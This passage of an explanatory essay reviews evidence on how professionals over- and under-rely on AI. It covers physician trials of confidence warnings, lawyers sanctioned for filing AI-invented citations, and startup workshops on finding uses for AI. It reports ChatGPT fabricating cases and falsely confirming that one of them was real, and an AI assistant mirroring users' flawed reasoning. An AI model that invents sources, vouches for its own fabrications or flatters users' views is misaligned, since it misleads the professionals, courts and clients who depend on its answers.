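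In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer multiple-choice questions unaided. The physicians then saw the answer from CORA, an AI system that cites medical literature, and could change their own. In 48 instances the physician was initially right and CORA was wrong, and in 17 of those (35%) the physician gave up the correct answer. A lack of good advice cannot explain these errors, because the physicians had answered correctly before receiving any advice.

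Physicians made the opposite error about as often. When they were wrong and CORA was right, they failed to adopt the correct answer 61 times out of 171 (36%). Simply making these physicians more suspicious of CORA would have reduced the first error but increased this one.

Physicians also seem to defer more to a language model when they see its suggestion before forming their own view, according to research described in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. If the same advice is more persuasive when it comes first, false information cannot fully explain why physicians defer. The finding also supports having staff record their own answer before they see the software's.

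### The third trial: warnings on the screen

In June 2026, Qazi and colleagues reported a trial of a remedy built into the software. The 72 physicians, all trained in AI, assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw a notice of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each recommendation, a percentage rating and a red, orange or green light.

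According to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the researchers planned to set the lights using three AI models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1). Each model would rate its confidence in a recommendation, and the software would average the ratings. The light would be red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%. For example, if ChatGPT is usually right 85% of the time, ratings of 90%, 75% and 60% would average 75%, so the light would be red. Ratings of 95%, 90% and 85% would average 90%, so it would be orange.

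Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher, according to *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Both groups had AI training and the same recommendations, and nobody could chat with the model, so skill at writing prompts did not affect the result. The gain therefore came from the warnings, though the trial cannot separate the effect of the general notice from that of the lights. It also cannot show whether physicians need AI training to benefit from the warnings. Untrained physicians might have gained less because they did not know how to respond to a red light, or more because they trusted the model more to begin with.

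The second and third trials used different models and different physicians, and the third had no group with error-free advice. Comparing the 7.6 points with the 14 points lost in the second trial therefore can't show that warnings undo half the damage.

The warnings might also help less in a clinic. Half the recommendations in the trial were wrong, so physicians had many errors to catch. Suppose the warnings raise scores by 18 points on cases with wrong recommendations but lower them by three on cases with correct ones, because physicians doubt good advice. With equal numbers of each, the average gain is 7.5 points, close to the real result. If only 5% of recommendations are wrong, the same warnings lower the average score by about two points (0.05 × 18 − 0.95 × 3). They might still be worth having if the errors they help physicians catch are the dangerous ones.

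Planted errors may be easier for software to detect, too. The three models rated mistakes that researchers had inserted into advice from one of them. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, the same model may rate it confidently, and models from other companies may also miss it. A green light on a wrong diagnosis could be worse than no light. Researchers could check this by testing the lights on errors that ChatGPT made on its own.

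### Whether better tools do more than better-taught users

The third trial shows that changing the tool can help people who have already taken a course. After Goh and colleagues' disappointing result, a separate team made a similar case in *From Tool to Teammate*. They built a custom version of GPT-4 with standing instructions to collaborate with the physician on the diagnosis. The two groups that used it scored 85% and 82%, compared with 75% for physicians with their usual resources and 90% for the AI alone. The redesign probably helped, since physicians in Goh and colleagues' trial gained almost nothing from ordinary GPT-4, although the two studies had different participants.

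But features meant to make a tool safer can backfire. CORA displays its sources so that physicians can check its answers. When CORA was wrong, physicians kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 instances if they thought none of its citations supported its answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random, so the wrong answers that seemed to have support may simply have been more plausible. Still, a course that tells people to "check the sources" would not have protected a physician who checked a citation and misread it as support.

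People can also ignore a good warning. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a trial with 103 clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. About half had an AI system that read their notes and showed a red alert when it classified something as wrong or harmful. These alerts were about the clinician's decision, unlike the lights in Pakistan, which concerned the AI's advice. Experts reviewed the advice behind 1,000 red alerts and rated it mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 cases. The clinicians fully followed the advice in only 195 cases and rejected it in 232, and the experts judged 716 of the 1,000 responses unjustified.

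This looks like under-reliance on a large scale, and it may help explain why the system did not clearly benefit patients. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the AI and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not, a difference that chance could easily explain. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study of the system at the same clinic network, reports 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, but also that these results required an active effort to get clinicians to use it.

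The evidence for training comes mostly from outside medicine. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students who took a workshop were less likely than untrained students to accept vague ready-made questions to ask an AI (51.5% against 66.7%), and they judged its answers more accurately. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), 60 people ranked items for survival in an emergency, first alone and then with an AI assistant. Those who started with a poor ranking got worse advice because the assistant tended to mirror their reasoning. Training in how to word requests reduced the mirroring but did not eliminate it, and the researchers concluded that the systems themselves need to change.

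The evidence is weaker for physicians. *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence* reports that general practitioners and internists scored higher on clinical scenarios when they used AI after a tailored course. But it compared the scores of volunteers who completed tests both before and after the course, so the improvement could have come from the AI or from practice with the test rather than the course.

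Better tools have therefore not been shown to help more than better training for users. A randomised trial with physicians supports the use of warnings, and the 20-hour course lacks such evidence because nobody randomly assigned it. An employer whose software produces reliable warnings has good reason to switch them on without waiting for a training programme. It should then count how often staff ignore correct warnings, because the Kenyan clinicians' responses suggest that a course could help with this problem.

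A direct test would randomly assign physicians to four groups: the course, the warnings, both or neither. All would receive the same mixture of sound and flawed advice. Judging by the precision of the second and third trials, roughly 60 to 120 physicians would give an 80% chance of detecting a seven-point benefit from the course. Testing whether the course and the warnings work better together would take several times as many.

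## Lawyers who filed citations invented by AI

Researchers made sure that the AI would be wrong on some of the test cases they gave consultants and physicians. Court filings show similar mistakes in real work. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that courts worldwide have issued more than 2,000 decisions involving material that AI made up, mostly citations of cases that do not exist. The best-known decision involved a lawyer who did not know that ChatGPT could invent a case. Ignorance is a weaker explanation for some later decisions, including one involving a firm with compulsory AI training.

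### What the lawyer in Mata v. Avianca believed

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying a metal serving cart had struck his knee during a flight. Avianca asked a federal court in New York to dismiss the claim because he had missed the two-year deadline in a treaty on international air travel. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, needed earlier decisions to show that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the two-year period.

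Schwartz had about 30 years' experience, but in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him only limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he had heard about from the press and his family but had never used. He assumed that it was "like a super search engine", according to *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge Castel's June 2023 order punishing the lawyers. Unlike a search engine, ChatGPT can make up cases. When Schwartz asked for cases that supported his argument, it produced six that did not exist, with judges' names and quotations.

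Schwartz used his research service to confirm two of the cases that ChatGPT had given him, but he could not find another, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. He relied on it in court anyway, thinking it might be unpublished or hard to access.

How much a failed search for a case should worry someone depends on how often they think the tool invents cases. Suppose the sources Schwartz searched missed half of all real federal cases. If he thought ChatGPT had a one in 10,000 chance of inventing a case, a failed search would raise his estimate to only about two in 10,000. If he had known that it invented, say, 30% of such citations, the same failed search would have raised it to 46%, or 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5). Schwartz knew how to look up a case, but he misread the result because he didn't know that language models invent citations.

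That explains the first filing much better than it explains what Schwartz did over the next two months. In March 2023, Avianca's lawyers told the court they could not find most of the cases. In April, the judge ordered copies, and Schwartz supplied excerpts that ChatGPT had written. He also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it said yes. He suggested in his first sworn statement that this answer had reassured him, but said in his second that he was already suspicious when he asked.

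Castel did not believe that Schwartz first learned of the problem in May. He found that both lawyers on the case had acted in bad faith, citing "conscious avoidance" and false statements to the court. He wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted the problem soon after the first challenge. He fined them and their firm $5,000.

The other lawyer, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing because Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court. He read it for flow and grammar, looked up none of the cases and declared under penalty of perjury that it was true. He trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years. A course on AI would probably not have helped LoDuca, because he would also have missed the fake cases if Schwartz had made them up himself.

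### How many cases there are

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, began compiling a public database of such decisions in April 2025. The totals below come from MPR News (2025), Ochsner's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, the database (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*), the legal data company Vaquill (2026) and Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

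| Date | Decisions in the database |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | 206 |
| December 2025 | 712 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 |

Most of these decisions involve people representing themselves, who account for 885 (59%) of the 1,492 US entries that Vaquill counted in October 2026. Lawyers account for 587 (39%). US entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

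The quarterly totals for everyone are now falling. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Part of the fall is probably due to a delay in finding decisions. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, but only 117 of its cases date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions must be older. The totals for the latest quarters will probably rise too.

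Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools for the decline, but newer models don't always invent fewer citations. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* describes an experiment in which researchers gave eight generations of free ChatGPT models about 100 legal drafting requests and checked more than 8,000 of the resulting citations. GPT-5.1 invented 6.57% of its citations, a significant increase after earlier improvement. But GPT-5.1 is no longer current, so Charlotin could still be right about 2026.

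If a model has a 6.57% chance of inventing each citation, independently of the others, an unchecked brief with 20 citations has a 74% chance of containing at least one fake. With a much better model that has a 1% chance of inventing each citation, the chance is still 18%.

The database cannot show how often lawyers file invented citations. It includes a case only if someone noticed the problem, a court discussed it in a decision and Charlotin found that decision. Some entries record only a warning, and in a few the court never confirmed that AI was used. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI, so the count cannot be turned into a rate. The rise from 4 to 361 also partly reflects that judges are more alert and that the database, to which people send cases, is better known.

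Charlotin's own comments show how hard it is to judge the scale of the problem from his count. In July 2025, he suspected there were "many, many, many more" cases than he had found. By November 2026, he had concluded that there weren't that many, all things considered. Both views could be right, because even several times the recorded number would be a tiny share of everything lawyers file.

A fall in invented citations might also hide other mistakes. Hicks warns that AI can cite a real case for a point it does not support, or rely on a decision that a court has since set aside. These errors look like ordinary legal writing, so they are less likely to end up in the database.

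### A firm with compulsory training

In April 2026, the Wall Street law firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a bankruptcy judge in New York for an emergency motion that contained material invented by AI. The firm advises OpenAI on the safe deployment of AI, according to Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency 'Please Don't Sanction Us'* (2026). It already had two compulsory training modules, tracked who completed them, and told lawyers in its office manual to "trust nothing and verify everything".

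Sullivan & Cromwell sent the judge roughly 40 corrections to the motion and related documents. The errors included wrong volume and page numbers and quotations that did not appear in the cited cases. Opposing lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner had spotted the errors, according to Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*.

Andrew Dietderich, the partner who wrote the apology, said that the firm's AI policies "were not followed" and that a separate review of the citations had also missed the errors, including some that seemed to be ordinary human mistakes. If the firm enforced its training requirement, whoever used the AI had been told to verify its output. In that case, the person knew the rule and didn't follow it, perhaps partly out of haste, since this was an emergency motion.

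The failed review is at least as important. Checking a brief against its sources requires no knowledge of AI, and law firms had junior lawyers do it long before ChatGPT. The reviewers missed human errors as well as AI ones, so more AI training might not have improved their checking.

One failure at a large firm shows that training and a written rule did not guarantee that lawyers would check their citations. Similarly, physicians with 20 hours of AI training could still be misled by bad advice. The firm's training may still have helped, because nobody outside the firm knows how many invented citations its lawyers caught.

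### Delegation, haste and ignored warnings

Some lawyers did not know that anyone had used AI. In *Garner v. Kadince*, a Utah case from May 2025, an unlicensed law clerk took false citations from ChatGPT. Neither of the lawyers responsible reviewed the petition before filing it, according to Charlotin's summary. Their firm had no AI policy and adopted one only after the court demanded an explanation. A policy might have stopped the clerk from using the citations, but the lawyers could have caught them by reading the petition and looking up its cases.

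A brief filed in a Delaware federal court in 2025 contained authorities invented by AI, and a magistrate judge later found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them but spared the local lawyer, who said he had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for the errors.

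In *LeTennier*, an appeal, a lawyer filed papers containing 23 fake citations. Many of them came after the lawyer had been alerted to the problem, according to *Beyond the Mirage*, an article from the New York State Bar Association, so ignorance of the risk explains this case even less well. The lawyer argued that 90% of the citations were accurate, but the court imposed a $5,000 sanction for the fake ones.

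Some lawyers may now know that ChatGPT invents cases without realising that other AI products can too. A senior prosecutor in England cited a non-existent case that apparently came from an AI answer to an ordinary internet search, according to a Guardian report quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026). In an American case, *Farris*, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, an AI product for lawyers, and the appeals court said that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal suppliers. Vaquill found 117 US entries involving lawyers that name a tool, of which roughly 30 to 40 name a product made for lawyers. A course that warned only about ChatGPT would leave out these tools.

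These cases were not chosen at random, and the database does not classify causes, so it cannot show what share of the lawyers were ignorant, rushed or careless. But the cases do show that lack of knowledge is just one of the reasons professionals make wrong decisions about AI. A course that only explained how AI works would not address the others.

### What courts did about it

Judges have responded very unevenly. Of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, 158 record a payment of more than $1, with a median of $3,000. The largest, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, was $110,204.38. These figures include opponents' legal fees as well as fines. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a case in which most of a panel of federal appeals judges only reminded a lawyer to take care. Another judge on the panel objected, citing "an astonishing number" of errors.

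Some penalties affect a lawyer's right to practise. In June 2026, the federal appeals court for the western United States fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The European Court of Human Rights banned a Romanian lawyer whose submission was full of inaccuracies (So, 2026, *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use*). In Ontario, a lawyer owed the profession's regulator $31,150 in costs after a disciplinary case (Law Times, 2026, *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO*).

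Clients can suffer too. A federal judge in New York punished a lawyer with "case-terminating" sanctions, which end the case, and ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his use of AI, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. But Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers still win despite the fake citations because they are right about the underlying dispute.

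Many of the harsher penalties were for dishonesty as well as the original mistake. A Colorado lawyer found the invented citations before a hearing, kept quiet and then falsely blamed an intern. The state's disciplinary judge suspended him for a year and a day, though he had to serve only 90 days. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, an appeals court imposed a $2,500 penalty and said it would probably have imposed less if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. Knowing how AI works would not have made these lawyers more candid.

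### Whether compulsory courses prevent repeats

Some judges order training. One fined a lawyer $1,000 and required a three-hour course on using AI in legal practice, writing that ignorance of the risks "is no longer an excuse", according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). If lawyers already know the risks, a course would need to change how they check their work, because one that mainly describes the risks will teach them little.

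No study appears to have tested whether these courses stop lawyers from filing invented citations again. A low rate of repeat offences would not prove that the courses work, because a fine and public embarrassment are probably deterrents on their own.

A randomised trial with sanctioned lawyers may not be practical. If 2% of sanctioned lawyers would offend again and a course halved this to 1%, a trial would need about 2,300 lawyers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The database has only 587 US entries involving lawyers. A more realistic test would randomly assign practising lawyers to a course or a waiting list. Some months later, researchers would give them a brief containing several planted fake citations and count how many they found under time pressure.

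Courts have also tried requiring lawyers to certify their citations. In May 2026, the Florida Supreme Court began requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurately cited, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The western appeals court required the firm it had punished to certify its citations for two years. Another federal appeals court considered a certification rule for everyone but did not adopt it.

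*Mata* gives some reason to doubt that signatures are enough. Under federal rules, a lawyer who files a document already certifies that they made a reasonable inquiry, and LoDuca signed without making one. A more specific promise might still help if it reminds a busy lawyer to look up the cases.

Software can do part of the checking. The Free Law Project, a non-profit, offers a free service that checks whether a cited case exists, and a version for developers that compares every citation in a brief against more than 18 million citations. Hicks stresses that these tools cannot determine whether a case supports the lawyer's argument, which still takes careful reading. Someone also has to act on the results, which Schwartz did not do when he could not find *Varghese*.

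### Whether lawyers are unusual

Lawyers are probably not unusual in failing to check AI output. *This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem* (Cawley, 2026) reports that barely any workers verify the information AI gives them. This description is imprecise, and people's accounts of their own checking may differ from what they do, but it fits the Argentine experiment, in which most people who used the AI assistant pasted its text in full.

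Lawyers who file invented citations seem unusually easy to catch. Their citations are public and specific, and an opponent has a strong reason to look them up. Opposing lawyers flagged the problem in both *Mata* and the Sullivan & Cromwell case. A transportation planner who puts an invented reference in a report may never have a reader with as strong a reason to check it.

That difference may affect whether people check at all. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) cites a March 2026 paper that found service workers failed to check AI-generated content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. Axios adds that checking can take up the time AI saves. It also mentions a journalist who covered AI and lost his job for publishing quotations that AI had invented, so even specialist knowledge does not guarantee that people check.

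Whether checking citations saves a lawyer money depends on how likely fakes are to be caught. As a rough illustration, suppose that AI invents 1% of citations, that looking one up takes $5 of a lawyer's time and that being caught with a fake costs the lawyer $3,000. If every fake were caught, each unchecked citation would carry an expected loss of $30 (0.01 × $3,000), so checking would save money. If fewer than one in six fakes were caught, checking would cost the lawyer more than it saved, even though the client might still lose the case. Employers in fields without opposing lawyers to catch fakes could raise the chance of detection by regularly picking a few finished documents at random and looking up every reference.

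## Workshops built on examples of successful use

Qian and colleagues advise showing professionals successful uses of AI, and the best test of this advice comes from startups. Founders who studied how other companies had reorganised their work around AI found more uses for it than founders given the same tools and technical training alone, and their companies earned more. But few employees can reorganise a company as founders can, and the evidence for one-off sessions is much weaker.

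### An experiment with 515 startups

In *Mapping AI into Production*, Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) studied 515 startups in an online accelerator that the business school INSEAD ran in autumn 2025 to help founders develop a business and meet investors. The typical startup had a team of four, according to Nielsen's *Redesigning Workflows for AI*.

In *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*, Buteau describes an experiment with 515 startups. Every startup received about $25,000 worth of credits and tools from companies such as OpenAI and Google Cloud, and three hours of technical training a week. The researchers varied only the topic of a weekly one-hour workshop. They randomly assigned 255 startups to learn about companies that had reorganised their work around AI and 260 to learn about general business methods.

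The AI workshops used diagrams of a company's work before and after AI changed it. One example was FazeShift, a startup that handles customers' unpaid invoices. The usual process has eight steps, and clerks copy information between spreadsheets, accounting software and bank websites. FazeShift used AI to move the information through the whole process, and people dealt only with the cases it flagged. Another example was Gamma, which makes presentation software. It used AI to study how customers used the product and to generate new versions, so one manager could do work that had needed a team. Gamma also had to start testing whether the AI's versions were better.

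| Outcome | Startups shown AI examples, compared with the others |
|---|---|
| Uses found for AI | 8.8 against 6.1 (44% more) |
| Tasks completed | 12% more |
| Chance of launching a product | 4.7 percentage points higher |
| Chance of winning paying customers | 11 percentage points (18%) higher |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as much |
| Outside investment sought | 39.5% less (about $220,000) |
| Demand for staff | No change |

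Almost all the extra tasks were internal, such as building products and financial models. The two groups did about the same amount of selling and meeting with investors.

Founders reported their own uses of AI, and those who had spent weeks hearing about such uses may have been more likely to notice and report them. Human reviewers removed duplicates and invalid entries, which limits the problem. But one use that counted had little to do with running a company. It was drafting answers for an application to the accelerator, according to thinkingaides in *The Mapping Problem*, a blog post about the full paper.

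Encouragement without the examples might also have produced part of the gain. *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2025), the trial's registration, says that the workshops explicitly encouraged founders to use AI throughout their firms.

### What lies behind the revenue figure

Founders reported their revenue in weekly surveys. The registration lists revenue as a secondary outcome. The primary outcomes were the number of AI uses, an index of business progress and survival six months after the programme. Researchers who measure many outcomes are more likely to find a large difference in at least one by chance, so the revenue result deserves somewhat more caution than the result for the number of uses. The paper came out in March 2026, too early to report six-month survival.

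The revenue gains were largest among startups in the top tenth of their group by revenue. According to Thinkingaides's reading of a chart in the paper, 46.6% of the startups shown AI examples had any revenue, compared with 48.1% of the others. If so, more than half the startups in each group earned nothing, and the workshops raised total revenue without raising the share of startups that earned any.

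Suppose that of every ten startups in the comparison group, five earn nothing, four earn $5,000 each and one earns $60,000, for an average of $8,000. If the workshops raise the top startup's revenue to $132,000 and do nothing for the other nine, the average rises to $15,200, or 1.9 times as much.

The average is also imprecise because it depends on so few companies. The top tenth of each group contains only about 26 startups. If groups as large as the real ones had the invented revenues above, the margin of error on the ratio would run from about 1.3 to 2.9. Real revenues vary more within the top tenth, which would widen the margin, but adjusting for each startup's earlier revenue would narrow it.

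The 11-point rise in startups with paying customers equals 18%, which implies that about 61% of the comparison group and 72% of the other group had them. With groups of this size, the margin of error is roughly eight points either way, so the true benefit was probably between three and 19 points. By the same rough calculation, the 4.7-point difference in product launches could easily be due to chance. It is odd that so many startups had paying customers when fewer than half had revenue. The registration lists customers and revenue as separate milestones, so some of these customers may not yet have paid.

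Buteau reports that each additional use of AI was associated with a 26% increase in revenue. This is mostly the same revenue result expressed per use, not separate evidence. The startups shown AI examples found 2.7 more uses, and 1.26 to the power of 2.7 is about 1.9. The 26% figure also assumes that the workshops raised revenue only by increasing the number of uses. That assumption would fail if, for example, a founder also learned a better way to price a service.

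### Demand for staff and investment

The registration defines demand for staff as the kinds of skills founders expected to advertise for. The lack of change therefore describes founders' plans over a few weeks, not how many people they later employed. This measure cannot establish Nielsen's conclusion that AI caused no job losses in the experiment.

A company that doubles its revenue without planning to hire more people also needs fewer workers per dollar of revenue. Kim and Koning (2026) found in *AI-Native Firms* that startups built around AI were 25% smaller than other startups of the same age and industry, and that their share of entry-level workers was about 15% lower. This comparison was not an experiment, so AI may not explain the whole difference.

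The content of the workshops may partly explain why founders sought less investment. One case study was Ranger, a software-testing company that sold its service from the first day and put off raising money. Founders who heard that story might have asked investors for less even if AI had saved them no money.

### The mapping problem

The workshops addressed what Kim, Kim and Koning call the "mapping problem", the problem of discovering where and how AI creates value in a firm's own work. A person can understand language models well and still have no idea what to use one for in their job.

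Suppose an insurance claim takes ten days to settle. Drafting the decision takes the handler an hour, and most of the rest is spent waiting for documents the customer forgot to send. Using AI to check each claim as it arrives and ask for missing documents straight away could save a week. The more obvious use, drafting the decision, would save half an hour, and the customer would still wait ten days. To spot the better use, the handler needs to know what AI can do and what causes the delay.

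*Bridging the AI gap* (Warren, 2025) describes a survey of people in law, accounting and government by Thomson Reuters, which sells AI tools to these professions. While 96% had at least a basic awareness of AI, 71% said they did not have a good understanding of how to apply it in their careers. Those with good or expert knowledge were 2.8 times as likely to see their organisation benefit from AI, though staff may also learn more about AI in organisations that already benefit from it.

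The startup experiment is better evidence because the comparison group had tools and technical training but still found fewer uses for AI. The workshops also helped non-technical founders about as much as technical ones, which suggests that technical skill was not the main obstacle. However, with 515 startups, the experiment could detect only a fairly large difference between these two groups.

This supports Qian and colleagues' advice to connect theory with practice, and it suggests that good examples can reduce under-reliance. It provides little reassurance about over-reliance because, as thinkingaides points out, the researchers counted completed tasks and did not measure the quality of the work or the number of errors. For example, one startup used an AI agent as a clinical affairs specialist to draft plans for running trials. The researchers counted this as a use found, and would have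 done so even if the plans had been wrong about the regulator's rules.

The experiment also didn't compare workshops built only on successes with workshops that included failures. The companies featured had reorganised around AI successfully, but others may have tried much the same thing and lost customers. This selection doesn't seem to have hurt the average founder over ten weeks, but a city that hands its signal timing to a faulty system has more to lose than a startup with a poor prototype.

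### Why founders are different from employees

In *Startups given examples of AI workflows found more uses for the technology*, Nordqvist (2026) warns against treating the results as a forecast for established businesses. The main reason is that founders have more authority than employees to change how work is done. The founder of a four-person company who hears about FazeShift can change how the company sends invoices that week. An engineer at a state transportation department who has the same idea may need approval from the finance, legal and IT departments, and perhaps a new contract with a supplier.

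An experiment in large firms shows how this limits what employees can do with AI. Researchers gave 7,137 employees at 66 firms access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into email, documents and meetings. *Who will solve the AI productivity puzzle* reports that the employees spent less time on email but no less time in meetings. People can change how they write email by themselves, but they usually need others to agree before they can shorten or cancel a meeting.

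Founders also keep much of what they gain, but an employee who discovers that AI can do half of their own job, or a colleague's, may not want to tell anyone. These founders had also chosen to join a programme called the AI Founder Sprint, so they were presumably keener on AI than typical office workers.

A fair test with employees would randomise whole teams rather than individuals, because one trained person can rarely reorganise a team's work. It would also let some teams change their procedures. If workshops helped only those teams, the obstacle for the others would be their lack of authority.

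### A fixed procedure for employees at Gap

Employers sometimes tell staff how to use AI without first looking for good uses. In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) tested one such procedure on 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap. The researchers work for Microsoft, and everyone in the experiment had access to its AI tool, Copilot.

Pairs of employees had half an hour to write a one-page plan for adopting AI in their part of the company. Half of the pairs could work however they liked. The others had to meet by video call, discuss the plan and then ask Copilot to write a first draft from the transcript.

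Pairs told to follow the procedure produced substantially fewer documents, and those documents were of lower quality. Of the 165 people assigned to the procedure whom the researchers could classify, only 37 (22%) met and used Copilot together as intended. Another 77 (47%) could not meet by video at all, and 51 met but did not use Copilot together. The results reflect what happened when an employer imposed the procedure under real conditions, including unreliable calls, so they don't establish that the procedure is bad for pairs who can carry it out.

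Each employee then received training and wrote a response to concerns about AI at Gap, such as privacy and job losses. People who had worked freely in the first task learned about Copilot's features and how to word requests. The others learned to treat AI as a "thought partner" or a smart intern, giving it context and improving its answers over several rounds. This second kind of training was associated with higher quality among the best documents, but with no clear gain among the rest.

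Even that result is shaky. The analysis includes only 210 documents from the 388 participants, and the two groups submitted documents at different rates. If struggling writers were more likely to give up in one group, the remaining documents from that group would look better regardless of the training's effect. An AI model graded the documents, and its grades were sensitive to length. Training people to go back and forth with Copilot may have led some of them to write longer documents rather than better ones.

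All the pairs who worked freely took part in the morning and all the pairs with the procedure in the afternoon, so tiredness could explain some of the poor results with the procedure. Tiredness is less likely to explain why the best documents were better after the thought-partner training, since those employees also worked in the afternoon.

The thought-partner group also became more positive about AI between the two tasks. Farach and colleagues warn that this was probably a carry-over effect from the first task. They did not measure beliefs before the experiment, so their first measurement came just after many of these employees had struggled with the video calls.

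Suppose both groups start with an average opinion of AI of 3.5 out of 5. The frustrating procedure lowers one group's average to 3.0, and after an easier task it returns to 3.5. The researchers see a rise of 0.5 in that group and none in the other, although neither group's average is higher than it was at the start. Measuring opinions before the procedure would have revealed this.

Founders in the startup workshops saw what had worked elsewhere and looked for an equivalent in their own companies, while the Gap employees received a procedure to follow. The founders got better results, which fits the idea that examples work best as starting points for finding one's own uses. But the two studies differ in many other ways, including their participants, length of training and outcomes measured, so comparing them cannot confirm that idea.

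### Engineering students who studied with ChatGPT

Another randomised trial examined AI as a training tool. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, recruited 179 students at Texas A&M University, most of them engineering undergraduates. The students spent at least three hours a day for three days studying how large language models work. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, while others could use anything except language models. All of them took an exam before and after.

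Students who used ChatGPT improved more on average, but the benefit varied widely. Anand and Idan found that "AI interaction competence" predicted who gained, while grades and prior knowledge did not. They use the term for the ability to word requests, filter the answers and verify them. Students low in this competence gained little from ChatGPT or did worse with it.

Anand and Idan recommend that firms offer short training in this competence, but their trial did not test such training. They measured students' existing competence with a self-assessment before the study began. Students who rated themselves highly may have differed in other ways, such as how much they enjoyed working with a chatbot. It is unclear why the self-ratings were more informative here than in Fernandes and colleagues' experiments.

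In the trial, the researchers also randomly gave some of the beginners using ChatGPT a list of essential topics and the order in which to study them, and their results varied less. Such a list would be easy to add to any course. But the researchers divided these beginners among four groups, so each probably had about 20 people or fewer. With 20 people per group, one group's scores would have to be about 60% more spread out than another's for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

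The researchers argue that students resemble people early in their careers who must learn something technical quickly. The comparison is reasonable for learning from a chatbot, but less convincing for a planner with 20 years of experience, whose main difficulty may be finding a use for AI in work they know well.

### Conference sessions and one-day workshops

*Identifying the Learning Needs of Construction Professionals for Artificial Intelligence* (Swarup, 2025) surveyed project managers, engineers, site supervisors and others in construction. They wanted training built around real problems on construction projects, in flexible formats such as online courses and workshops. Project managers were more interested in AI tools for managing projects, while engineers and supervisors wanted practice with safety and quality-control systems. These preferences can help someone plan a session, but they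 do not show that the session would work.

No randomised trial appears to have tested a single conference session on AI for working professionals. The closest equivalent is probably the half-hour briefing for BCG's consultants, which did not help them on the task that GPT-4 got wrong. The startup workshops are weak evidence that a one-off session would work, because founders attended every week and had to report their progress between sessions.

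Organisers typically evaluate a short workshop by asking participants to rate their own knowledge before and after, without a comparison group. Suppose a society of transportation engineers holds a one-day workshop on successful uses of AI. Forty people rate their knowledge at an average of 2.4 out of 5 in the morning and 3.4 in the afternoon, and the society reports that the workshop raised knowledge by one point.

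Perhaps only 25 people stayed to fill in the second questionnaire. If those 25 averaged 2.8 in the morning and the 15 who left early averaged about 1.7, those who stayed improved by only 0.6. The society could correct for this by comparing each person's two answers.

The other problems were harder to fix. Self-ratings are a poor guide to what people know, and participants may answer generously after a day with a friendly speaker. Some would also have learned about AI that month without the workshop, though this matters more when the second questionnaire arrives weeks later. Most importantly, the rating cannot show whether anyone later made a better decision about an AI product at work.

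The society could run an experiment at a conference by randomly assigning people to one of two rooms. Speakers in one room would describe three cities where an AI system worked, while those in the other would describe two of those cities and one that cancelled its contract. Everyone would then assess the same suppliers' proposals, some sound and some seriously flawed, and the organisers would count how many flawed proposals each group accepted and how many sound ones it rejected. With about 130 people, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a moderate difference (half a standard deviation), and many conferences attract more people than that.

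Adding a third room with a talk on another subject would show whether either session was better than none. Repeating the exercise by email two months later would show whether the effect lasted.

### What colleagues hide from each other

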